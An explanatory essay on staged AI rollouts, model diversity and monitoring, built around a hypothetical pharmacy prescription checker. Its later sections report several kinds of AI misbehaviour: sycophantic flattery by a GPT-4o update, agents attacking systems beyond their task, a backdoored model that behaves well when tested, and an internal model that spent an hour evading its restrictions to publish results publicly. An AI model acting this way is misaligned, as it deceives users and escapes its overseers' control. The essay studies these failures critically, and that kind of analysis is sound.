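On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the US government forced it to. When the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The suspension was a short embargo that took the new model away from defenders along with everyone else. It came three months after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two decisions may be unrelated, but a government in a dispute with a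 company will find it hard to prove that it judges the company's models on safety alone. Its power to restrict access would be easier to defend if it published its criteria and had a deadline for each decision.

### When the model itself may misbehave

The danger discussed so far comes from people who would misuse a model that does as they ask. A developer may also restrict a model because it might do harm that nobody asked for. Vetting users does little to prevent this, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the user is an honest engineer at a water company.

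The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google lists separate safeguards against misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. Google monitors the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also monitors the model's written reasoning and actions for misbehaviour, and stops the model when necessary. Trusted defenders get Argon without the cyber guardrails, which makes sense if the only question is whether to trust the defenders. But if the model itself might attack something outside its task, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the users with the fewest restrictions are also the most exposed to that risk.

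The risk of misuse and the risk that the model will misbehave call for different first users. A developer worried about misuse should begin with the organisations whose systems matter most, such as power and water companies, because they have the most to lose once attackers have similar models. A developer worried about misbehaviour should let the model act freely in those organisations last, and start where mistakes do little harm and somebody is watching. A developer worried about both can give a water company the model's results without giving it the model, as Anthropic's scanning service does. The model then can't access the company's systems, and a person has to approve each patch, though a faulty patch may still look sound.

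Restrictions meant to prevent misuse should also end under different conditions from restrictions on a model that itself misbehaves. Restrictions against misuse can end when most machines have the patches, when the filters are good enough, or when attackers already have an equally capable model. That attackers have such a model is no reason to release one that misbehaves, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because every further copy would add to the harm.

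The pharmacy chain faces both dangers on a small scale. If customers could use the checker through an app, a forger could submit altered prescriptions until one passed, so the chain has good reason to let only its staff use it. But that rule wouldn't protect a patient if the checker misread "weekly" on her prescription. A pharmacist would still need to check the prescription again, however trustworthy the staff member using the checker was.

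## Deciding whether to spread the work over different sites and systems

A fault shared by every copy of an AI system can affect all of an organisation's first users, however carefully it chooses them. The organisation can limit the damage from a single event by spreading the work over separate sites or different systems.

### Separate places

The U.S. Air Force plans to disperse its aircraft under a doctrine called Agile Combat Employment, set out in *Air Force Doctrine Note 1-21* (2022). Aircraft move among clusters of sites, each with a permanent base and one or more temporary ones, so that an enemy has more places to find and hit. *ACE's Defensive Blind Spot* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) describes recent attacks that show why this is useful. Iranian missiles and drones severely damaged the American air operations centre in Qatar, but control of the region's aircraft had already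 moved to a base in South Carolina.

Each site needs its own fuel, ammunition, repairs and communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the programme's 2025 budget request as $538 million. Each site also needs protection from the air, but the Army, which owns most of the defensive missiles, doesn't get more of them when the Air Force adds airfields. Air & Space Forces Magazine warns that the result may be "distributed fragility". The article is by someone who helped set up an Air Force laboratory for base defence and so has some reason to stress the problem, but spreading the same number of missiles over more airfields does leave fewer for each.

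Suppose an attack destroys all the aircraft at a defended base one time in five and at an undefended base four times in five. If 40 aircraft share one defended base, an attack destroys 8 on average. If they are spread equally over four bases, only one of them defended, an attack on an undefended base also destroys 8 on average, though never more than 10. But an enemy who can attack all four bases at once will destroy 26 on average.

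In 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from hiding places inside Russia and damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft at four air bases. The distance between the bases didn't help, because the aircraft at all four were unprotected against small drones.

Identical software likewise has the same weakness at every site, so a second data centre wouldn't stop the pharmacy chain's checker from misreading "weekly".

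### Two models instead of one

The chain needs a second checker, built on a different model, to guard against a fault that disables every copy of the first model. Suppose makers issue a new version each January, and each new version has a 5 per cent chance of such a fault. With one model, the chain has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the checker in all 10,000 shops.

Now suppose half the shops use a second model whose faults are independent of the first's. The chance of losing exactly half the shops is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent, and of losing all of them 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent.

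Faults in the two models may not be independent, since both makers may have trained their models on much the same text. If a fault in one model makes a fault in the other 40 per cent likely, the chance of losing all the shops is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 per cent, and the chance of losing exactly half is 2 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 6 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing half the shops | Chance of losing all shops | Average number of shops lost a year |
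|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 5% | 500 |
| Two models, independent faults | 9.5% | 0.25% | 500 |
| Two models, related faults | 6% | 2% | 500 |

The average loss is the same in every row, so the choice depends on whether one total failure is worse than two partial ones. A total failure is usually worse if help is limited, because relief pharmacists and neighbouring shops can cover for a partial failure more easily than a total one. But if every failure, whatever its size, brings an investigation and a week of bad press, the chain may prefer one model, since using two means some failure in 8 to 10 per cent of years instead of 5 per cent.

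The average loss also changes if the chain can move shops from a failed model to a working one. If a repair takes ten days and a move takes one, the chain loses an average of 5,000 shop-days a year with one model, 725 with two independent models and 2,300 with two related ones. Most of the 2,300 comes from years in which both models fail, leaving no working model to move shops to.

Using two models also makes faults easier to spot, because the chain can compare shops that use different models. If only one model misreads "weekly", about 50 mishandled prescriptions a day will turn up in the half of the shops that use it and none in the other half.

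### Splitting the work or checking it twice

The chain could instead send every prescription to both models and release a bottle only if both approve it. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, covers using different models for different regions and using several models for a single decision.

Splitting the work between models limits how many patients depend on any one model, but only one model still checks each patient's prescription. Suppose the chain handles 10,000 dangerous prescriptions a day and each model misses one in 1,000 of them. The chain misses ten a day whether it uses one model or splits the work between two. If both models check every prescription and their misses are independent, it misses one every 100 days. But if the second model misses 40 per cent of what the first misses, the chain misses four a day.

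Checking with two models can give the pharmacists up to twice as many false alarms, and if both models must approve, a breakdown of either stops the whole chain. Double-checking works best where stopping is safe. In the 1980s, the Swedish railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. A pharmacy can similarly leave a bottle on the counter until a pharmacist has looked at it.

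Both arrangements depend on how often different systems fail together, and researchers have mostly studied this by having several programs vote on the same inputs.

### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed that several teams should write the same program independently and let the majority decide each output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on one million random inputs.

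Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

More than one programmer forgot that, when three points lie on a straight line, the other two can be in opposite directions as seen from one of them, not just in the same direction. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers had not prevented them.

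Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected, blaming a "casual programming process", the small size of the program and weak testing. They argued that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics' latest study had counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures, which matters because two faults that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input.

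The reply cites a separate experiment in which NASA and four universities produced 20 programs. The experiment used methods close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part. It also found that the failures were not independent. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that the analogy with spare hardware is doubtful because parts tend to wear out independently, but design faults need not be independent. Even so, Cai, Lyu and Vouk later called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the critics.

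Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one small program written mostly by inexperienced students. Voting still helped in their experiment. The average group of three programs failed at a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed at a rate of roughly 0.000001.

Few organisations used the method outside safety-critical work, because N programs cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made additional versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs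 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The main cause was again a geometry mistake, which appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages.

Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. About 32 per cent of the groups still failed on some inputs, compared with 44 per cent of single programs. Those groups failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. When two programs in a group had the shared mistake, adding the third barely helped.

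### Language models from different makers

A pharmacy checker reads prescriptions directly, so the errors models make in their own answers are more relevant to the chain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public rankings of models. In one, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

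After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first ranking and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A buyer can't always tell from the names which models are related. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

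These percentages can't replace the 40 per cent in the pharmacy example, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and the chain needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Errors in the answer key may also account for some of the agreement, because where the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines how often two models are both wrong with how often they then choose the same answer, but so far only on difficult science questions.

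Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15 per cent of the squared error, compared with 67 per cent if their errors were unrelated. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

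Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much mixing models improves voting. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. Single programs that passed a basic check were fully correct 88 per cent of the time, and voting groups of three were 90 per cent of the time. This improvement was 43 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. For groups from a single model, the share was only 27 per cent. Giving the same model different instructions made almost no difference, so a chain can't create a second checker by rewording its prompt.

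In Nogueira and colleagues' study, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. Both results may be right, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and many of the models they tested were small or old. Neither study shows how today's best models would err on prescriptions.

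The chain can measure how often two models make the same errors by testing both on old prescriptions. If each model errs once in 1,000 prescriptions, a test on 30,000 should find about 30 errors from each. The models will almost certainly have no errors in common if their errors are independent, but will share about 12 if the second repeats 40 per cent of the first's. This test covers only everyday errors, so two models that differ on those may still share a rare fault that the test doesn't reveal.

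The chain needs pharmacists to decide which answers are right, because one model is a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

### When everyone chooses the same model

A chain can decide to use two models, but nobody makes that decision for a whole industry. Many decision-makers may therefore end up relying on the same algorithm, which economists and computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can lead to worse decisions overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each user's own judgement.

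A small example shows how. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own judgement puts her first 55 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 62 per cent of the time. When they don't put her first, she is equally likely to come second or third. If both firms use the algorithm and the first misses her, the second works from the same list and finds her only half the time. One of them hires her in

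0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 81 per cent of cases.

If both use their own judgement, the second firm takes a fresh look and finds her about 66 per cent of the time, so one of them hires her in

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 85 per cent of cases.

Yet each firm is more likely to hire her itself if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both will therefore adopt it, and together they will do worse.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of these exclusions may have been correct, because the applicants were unsuited to the job. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg, who argue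 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people find jobs and those with several offers can choose among them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

Even a small total loss can fall heavily on the same few people. If every pharmacy chain buys the leading AI prescription checker and it wrongly rejects one patient's unusual but correct dose, she will get the same refusal wherever she goes. A chain that chose a different model would help her, but that chain alone would bear the risk of using a weaker checker.

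### The price of a second model

The most accurate model is usually the first choice, so the second is likely to be worse. Suppose the second makes 15 errors in 100,000 prescriptions and the first makes 10. If half the shops use the second, the chain makes 25 more errors a day, or about 9,100 a year. It also loses 2,700 fewer shop-days a year to breakdowns, assuming that the two models' faults are related and that shops take one day to switch to the working model. If a checker prevents about half a mistake per shop each day, as assumed earlier, that avoids only about 1,350 mistakes a year. Splitting the work equally would therefore harm more patients than it protected, unless the two models were almost equally accurate or a breakdown did much more harm than an ordinary day without the checker.

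A second supplier also means a second connection to the patients' records. If each connection has an independent 2 per cent yearly chance of letting an intruder in, the yearly chance that at least one does is almost 4 per cent.

The chain also learns more slowly about each model. Ruling out a fatal error rate of one in 100 million takes 300 million checks, which would take 600 days per model instead of 300. Managers have two sets of updates to approve, and a pharmacist who moves between shops has to know the weaknesses of both checkers. The Pentagon, with eight suppliers of leading models, has these problems on a larger scale.

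Money spent on a second model could instead pay for more testing of the first or for more pharmacists to review its work. Knight and Leveson complained that only one of the university experiments had compared separately written programs with such alternatives.

The chain can get much of the protection with fewer extra errors by using the better model in almost every shop and keeping the other as a backup. In the example, this loses 2,300 shop-days a year on average, the same as an equal split, because the chain can still move shops to the working model when only one fails. However, a fault in the better model would affect nearly every shop on the first day. The backup may also fail when needed if nobody has been using it, so at least a few shops should use it every day. Using it in 500 shops would add 2.5 errors a day instead of 25, and the staff there would know how to use it.

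## Setting the stages of a rollout

Once the chain has chosen its checkers, it still has to expand from the first shop to the 10,000th. Starting small lets it stop with little loss, but before they begin, the managers need to decide which shops go first, what to measure, how large and how long each stage should be, and which results will make them move to the next stage or return to an earlier one. If they choose these rules after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose rules that the results already satisfy.

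### Drugs, software and driverless taxis

A new drug usually goes first to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to as many as 3,000. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. This process takes years. Even so, a trial on 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after the drug is on sale.

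Software companies go through their stages in days. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe a method they developed at Uber. In their example, a new feature reaches 1 per cent of users on the first day, then 5, 20, 50 and 100 per cent over the next four. At each stage the company can widen the release, leave it as it is or switch the feature off for everyone. Apple's App Store can also spread an update over seven days, but Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) point out in *Balancing Risk and Reward* that it does so on a fixed schedule. If nobody checks the results during the week, this slows the release without making it staged.

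Driverless-taxi companies expand their service by place and type of road as well as by number of users. In Miami, Waymo began running cars without a driver in November 2025, at first only for its own staff, and opened the service to the public in January 2026. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, it carried the public on ordinary streets for at least a year before taking them on motorways. One fault still came to light late. In December 2025, when its cars had covered over 100 million miles, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 of them because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. A trial held during the summer holidays could not have revealed this fault, however far the cars drove.

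The three industries move at different speeds partly because some can undo mistakes more easily than others. A software company can switch off a broken feature in minutes, but a drug company can't remove a drug from a patient who has taken it. The pharmacy chain can switch off its checker at once, but it can't recall a dose that someone has swallowed. It can therefore copy the software companies' quick comparisons, but it needs to widen the rollout somewhat more slowly, as drug companies do.

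### The first shops and the measures

If the managers start with 100 shops chosen at random and compare them with another 100 random shops, they can largely separate the checker's effect from differences in the staff's skill. Staff at shops that volunteer will put up with early problems, but they may also be better pharmacists. If the managers started with those shops, they couldn't tell how much of a good result was due to the checker.

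A purely random choice could leave out the few shops that serve a children's hospital. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature can do well in a couple of cities and fail when it reaches the rest. The chain should therefore draw some shops at random from each kind it runs. It may also be limited in how many shops it can start with, because a second pharmacist has to check the checker's work.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of shops. As in the tests, the managers should count the most serious mistakes separately, because a falling total can hide them. Pharmacists in 100 shops make about 100 mistakes a day. If the checker prevents half of these but adds three in which a weekly medicine is dispensed for daily use, the total still drops to about 53.

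Developers should also change one thing at a time. Zhao and colleagues give each new feature its own rollout, so that if something gets worse, developers know which feature caused it.

### How much each stage can reveal

When the checker runs in 100 shops, or 1 per cent of the chain, it handles 10,000 prescriptions a day. A fault that affects 3 prescriptions in 10,000 then appears three times a day on average. By the rule of three in reverse, the chance that it appears at least once on the first day is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent.

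It takes 30 million checks to have the same probability of finding a fault that affects one prescription in 10 million. That would take 3,000 days with 100 shops or 30 days with all of them.

| How often the fault occurs | Days needed with 100 shops | Days needed with 2,000 shops | Days needed with 10,000 shops | Failures in the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 300 a day |
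| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 1.5 | under 1 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 300 | 15 | 3 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 150 | 30 | 1 every 10 days |

Larger stages find faults sooner but expose more people to each one. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022) model this trade-off in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that 1,000 users find defects 20 times as fast as 50 testers, that 10,000 users find them 200 times as fast, and that the disruption from each failure grows with the share of users who have the software. They replayed the discovery of 136 defects in an old program under about 10,000 schedules. The fastest schedules caused the most disruption, and they doubt that any one schedule suits everybody. They also tried a program that had to learn its schedule during the rollout. On average, it caused almost three times as much disruption as the best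 equally fast fixed schedule, though they could identify the best fixed schedules only with hindsight.

The rule of three also helps to decide how fast to grow. After n clean checks, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many checks, it could therefore bring an average of

3/n × kn = 3k failures.

A chain that went from one clean day in 100 shops to a day in all 10,000 would run 100 times as many checks (k = 100) and might face 300 failures. On Uber's example schedule, the second day has five times as many checks as the first, so the chain might face 15 failures. It might face 10 on the third day, which has just over three times as many checks as the first two days together, and about 6 and 4 on the last two days. Growing by a multiple at each stage limits the possible failures at every step and still reaches the whole chain in five days.

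A staged rollout works only if managers hear about failures before the next stage begins. Suppose a fault affects 3 prescriptions in 10,000, and nobody notices until patients fall ill five days later. The five one-day stages would cause 3, 15, 60, 150 and 300 mistakes, or 528 in all, before the first report arrived. Keeping the system in the first 100 shops for those five days would cause only 15. Each stage should therefore last at least as long as the slowest important measure takes to show a fault. For a medicine that patients take for a month, that could easily be six weeks.

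### A budget for harm

Li and colleagues give a method for calculating the size of the next stage. The company first sets a harm budget, which is the most harm it will accept from the whole rollout, and a limit on the chance of exceeding that budget. Harm is the difference between the outcomes of people who got the new product and the outcomes they would have had without it. Since nobody can observe the outcomes they would have had, the company estimates them from a comparison group.

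After each stage, the algorithm updates its estimates of the product's effect and the remaining budget. It then finds the largest next stage that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below the limit. If even the smallest stage is too risky, the rollout stops. If there is no danger of exceeding the budget, half of all users get the product, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison.

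The company has to divide its overall limit among the stages. If it allows a chance Δ of exceeding the budget at each of T stages, the chance over the whole rollout is at most

1 − (1 − Δ)ᵀ.

Five stages with a 1 per cent chance each give 4.9 per cent.

As an illustration, suppose the chain will accept 200 extra mistakes over five stages of a week each. From its records it knows that a shop without the checker makes 7 mistakes a week on average, which is 1 per cent of 700 prescriptions. The managers' best guess is that the checker makes no difference, but they are unsure, with a standard deviation of 2 mistakes per shop per week. If m shops get the checker, the variance of the total harm is

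4m² + 14m.

The 4m² reflects doubt about the checker itself, which all the identical copies share, so it grows with the square of m. The 14m reflects ordinary luck, which partly cancels out between shops. (It is 7 for the mistakes that happen with the checker and 7 for those that would have happened without it.) A normally distributed quantity has a 1 per cent chance of being more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the largest permissible first stage is given by

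2.33 × √(4m² + 14m) = 200,

and m is 41. The size of the next stage then depends on what happens in those 41 shops:

| Change in mistakes per shop in the first week | Shops in the second stage |
|---|---|
| 1 fewer | 5,000 |
| No change | 169 |
| 1 more | 62 |
| 2 more | 27 |

The managers should worry that the next stage grows from 41 shops to 62 if the checker causes one more mistake per shop, even though the checker then appears to be doing harm. This happens because the algorithm is designed to widen use as fast as the budget allows, and there is still budget left. It needs a separate rule for withdrawing a product that looks harmful.

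If the checker instead prevents one mistake per shop, the rollout expands from 41 shops to 5,000. But the first week covered only 28,700 prescriptions, so a fatal fault that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions had about a 6 per cent chance of not appearing. In 5,000 shops it would occur 50 times a day. In this example, every mistake counts equally against the budget. Li and colleagues offer an extension to several outcomes, which the chain could use to set a much smaller budget for fatal mistakes. A company can also reserve part of the budget for later stages, which makes sense if it expects to change the product during the rollout.

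Drug researchers have long used similar statistical methods to adjust trials as results come in. Li and colleagues wrote that those methods are used to find the best treatment for patients rather than to widen use quickly, and that they knew of none that sets a budget for harm.

### Deciding when to go back

A conventional statistical test is designed to be run once, after all the data are in. A manager who checks every day and stops at the first significant difference will probably find one by chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout below a limit such as 5 per cent, however often she checks.

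A test that allows repeated checks during the rollout requires stronger evidence at each check. A conventional test raises an alarm when the two groups differ by about two standard errors, the usual measure of how much a difference varies by chance. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use requires a difference of at least three standard errors. A mild fault therefore takes longer to confirm than it would with a single, well-timed check, but a serious one can still end the rollout on the first afternoon.

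Zhao and colleagues also found that their test raised too many false alarms when they treated every visit to an app as independent, because one person with a bad connection can produce dozens of failures. They corrected this by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn. The pharmacy chain would have to make a similar correction for shops, since ten unusual prescriptions in one shop may all come from the same doctor.

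The lack of an alarm after a small stage is only weak evidence that the system has not deteriorated, because the test may have had too little data. In one of the schedules that Zhao and colleagues propose, the company waits to expand until the test would probably have detected any deterioration large enough to matter. A company that expands on fixed dates can reach full deployment without having had a good chance of detecting a problem.

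For grave errors, the managers can simply count. In 100 shops, the good checker from the first section makes a grave error every ten days and the bad one makes about nine a day. If the managers agree to withdraw the checker after three such errors in one day, they have a 99 per cent chance of catching the bad one on the first day. They would withdraw the good one by mistake about once in 18 years.

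After the checker is withdrawn and repaired, it should start again in a few shops. This is slow, but a repair can introduce new faults. In the model by Pritchard and colleagues, any failure also sends the software back to the developers and restarts the process.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which makes security software for companies, sent a new data file to its customers' Windows computers all at once. The file crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

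CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had trusted the file because it had tested this type of file in March, three similar ones had worked in April, and an automatic checker had approved the new one. But the checker had a bug, and the July file was the first to depend on a 21st piece of input, while the software supplied only 20. The earlier files had never used the 21st, so they couldn't have triggered the fault however long they ran.

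A small first stage would have been enough to reveal the fault in CrowdStrike's file, because the computers crashed almost as soon as they received it. If the company had sent the file to 1 per cent of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, but not data files like this one.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations were online again by 29 July. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* quotes the new procedure, under which such files go to a small test group, then to successively wider ones, and are rolled back if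 problems appear.

Changes to an AI checker's written instructions and list of abbreviations also need to go through stages, even though these files may look too minor for that. One wrong line in the list of abbreviations could make the checker misread "weekly" in every shop by the next morning.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI had tried out its update on some users first. On 25 April 2025 it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

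Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company went ahead because of favourable A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to the old and new versions. Testers had also been told to focus on tone and style, and had not been specifically warned about sycophancy.

A larger trial would probably have made things worse. People tend to like flattery, so ten times as many users would have given OpenAI more precise evidence that they liked the new version. The company needed a different measure, such as how often the model agreed with false statements, and someone with the authority to stop the launch based on the results. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

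The pharmacy chain could make the same mistake by judging the checker on how satisfied its pharmacists are. A checker that rarely interrupts them would score well even if it approved everything.

### Faults that stages miss

Rare faults are the easiest to plan for, because the managers can work out how long they would have to wait. To find a fault that occurs once in 10 million prescriptions, they can check the prescriptions where it would do most harm. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is for a medicine that can kill at the wrong dose, and the fault affects only these. It then occurs in one in 10,000 of them, so checking 30,000 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The chain fills 1,000 of these prescriptions a day, so a month's records would provide enough.

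This shortcut fails if the fault is somewhere the managers didn't think to look, so they have to keep counting serious errors after the last stage. They would learn faster by pooling their figures with other chains that use the same checker.

Even a very large trial can miss delayed harm if it is short. Merck sold its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Merck reported that the difference appeared only after 18 months. Critics disputed this, and there had already been signs of the danger in an earlier trial.

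For the pharmacy, one delayed harm could be that pharmacists gradually get worse at spotting errors themselves. The chain could detect this by keeping some shops without the checker for comparison. But if the checker prevents half a mistake per shop per day, leaving 50 shops without it for a year means about 9,000 avoidable mistakes. A less harmful test would be to ask pharmacists in the first shops to check a set of old prescriptions unaided every few months, and see whether they miss more errors over time.

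Other faults appear only when many copies are in use. Li and colleagues assume that what happens to one user doesn't depend on who else has the product. Most comparisons between two groups rest on the same assumption, which fails if copies affect one another. In the earlier example, the checkers share notes, and each failing copy passes its failure to an average of 1.1 others when every shop has the checker. If only a fifth of the shops have it, a failure has a fifth as many copies to reach, so the average is 0.22 and each original failure leads to about 1.3 failures in total, counting itself. With half the shops, the total is 2.2. Both stages look harmless, yet at full scale a single failure can spread through much of the chain.

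The managers can predict this if they trace which failures came from which. A total of 2.2 failures per original failure means that each copy passes its failure to 0.55 others on average, and doubling the number of shops would double that to 1.1. The managers can also equip every shop in one region before moving to the next. The copies there would mix almost as they would at full scale, as long as they shared notes only within the region. A regional trial would also show whether forgers start to target the checker once they meet it in every shop.

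### A system that waits

The hardest case is a system that behaves well until people use it widely. A model that can recognise a test might also recognise a small trial, perhaps from the date, the news or the number of requests it receives. If it were going to change its behaviour at 10,000 shops, the managers could not predict that change from clean results at 100 shops, however many they collected.

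No known commercial model has done this, but it is technically possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers put it there themselves, the experiment doesn't show how likely it is to arise by accident.

Testers need useful evidence about such a model from sources other than its record in small trials. They can simulate wide use, with false dates and invented traffic, and see whether the model's behavior changes. They can also check whether its training rewarded deception, or study its written reasoning and inner workings.

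Outside researchers have started to do some of this at OpenAI, which announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months to assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model is waiting for a better opportunity, a clean record in internal use is the weakest evidence that it is safe. The claims about training and reasoning matter more, because they concern why the model behaves as it does.

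ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, Goodfire will analyse models as they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi complains that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

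### OpenAI's three stages

AI developers also put models through stages before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in closed environments, which have had no live internet access since the attack on Hugging Face. Employees use the model for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get access in external deployment.

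OpenAI relies most on confinement at the research stage, when it knows least about how the model will behave. As the model gains more access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document, notes that the risk rises in internal deployment because employees can give the model access to more of the internet and of the company's messages, code and internal systems.

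The internal stage therefore involves few users, but the system may have very wide permissions. When a pharmacy chain tries its checker in 1 per cent of its shops, patients at the other 99 per cent are safe from its errors. An AI developer can't be sure that a system used only by its own staff will harm no one else. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the danger to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

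One such case occurred in the internal deployment that OpenAI paused in 2026, described earlier. Someone had told the long-running model to post its results only inside the company, but the model followed the different instructions of the public contest it was working on. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the results on a public website. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

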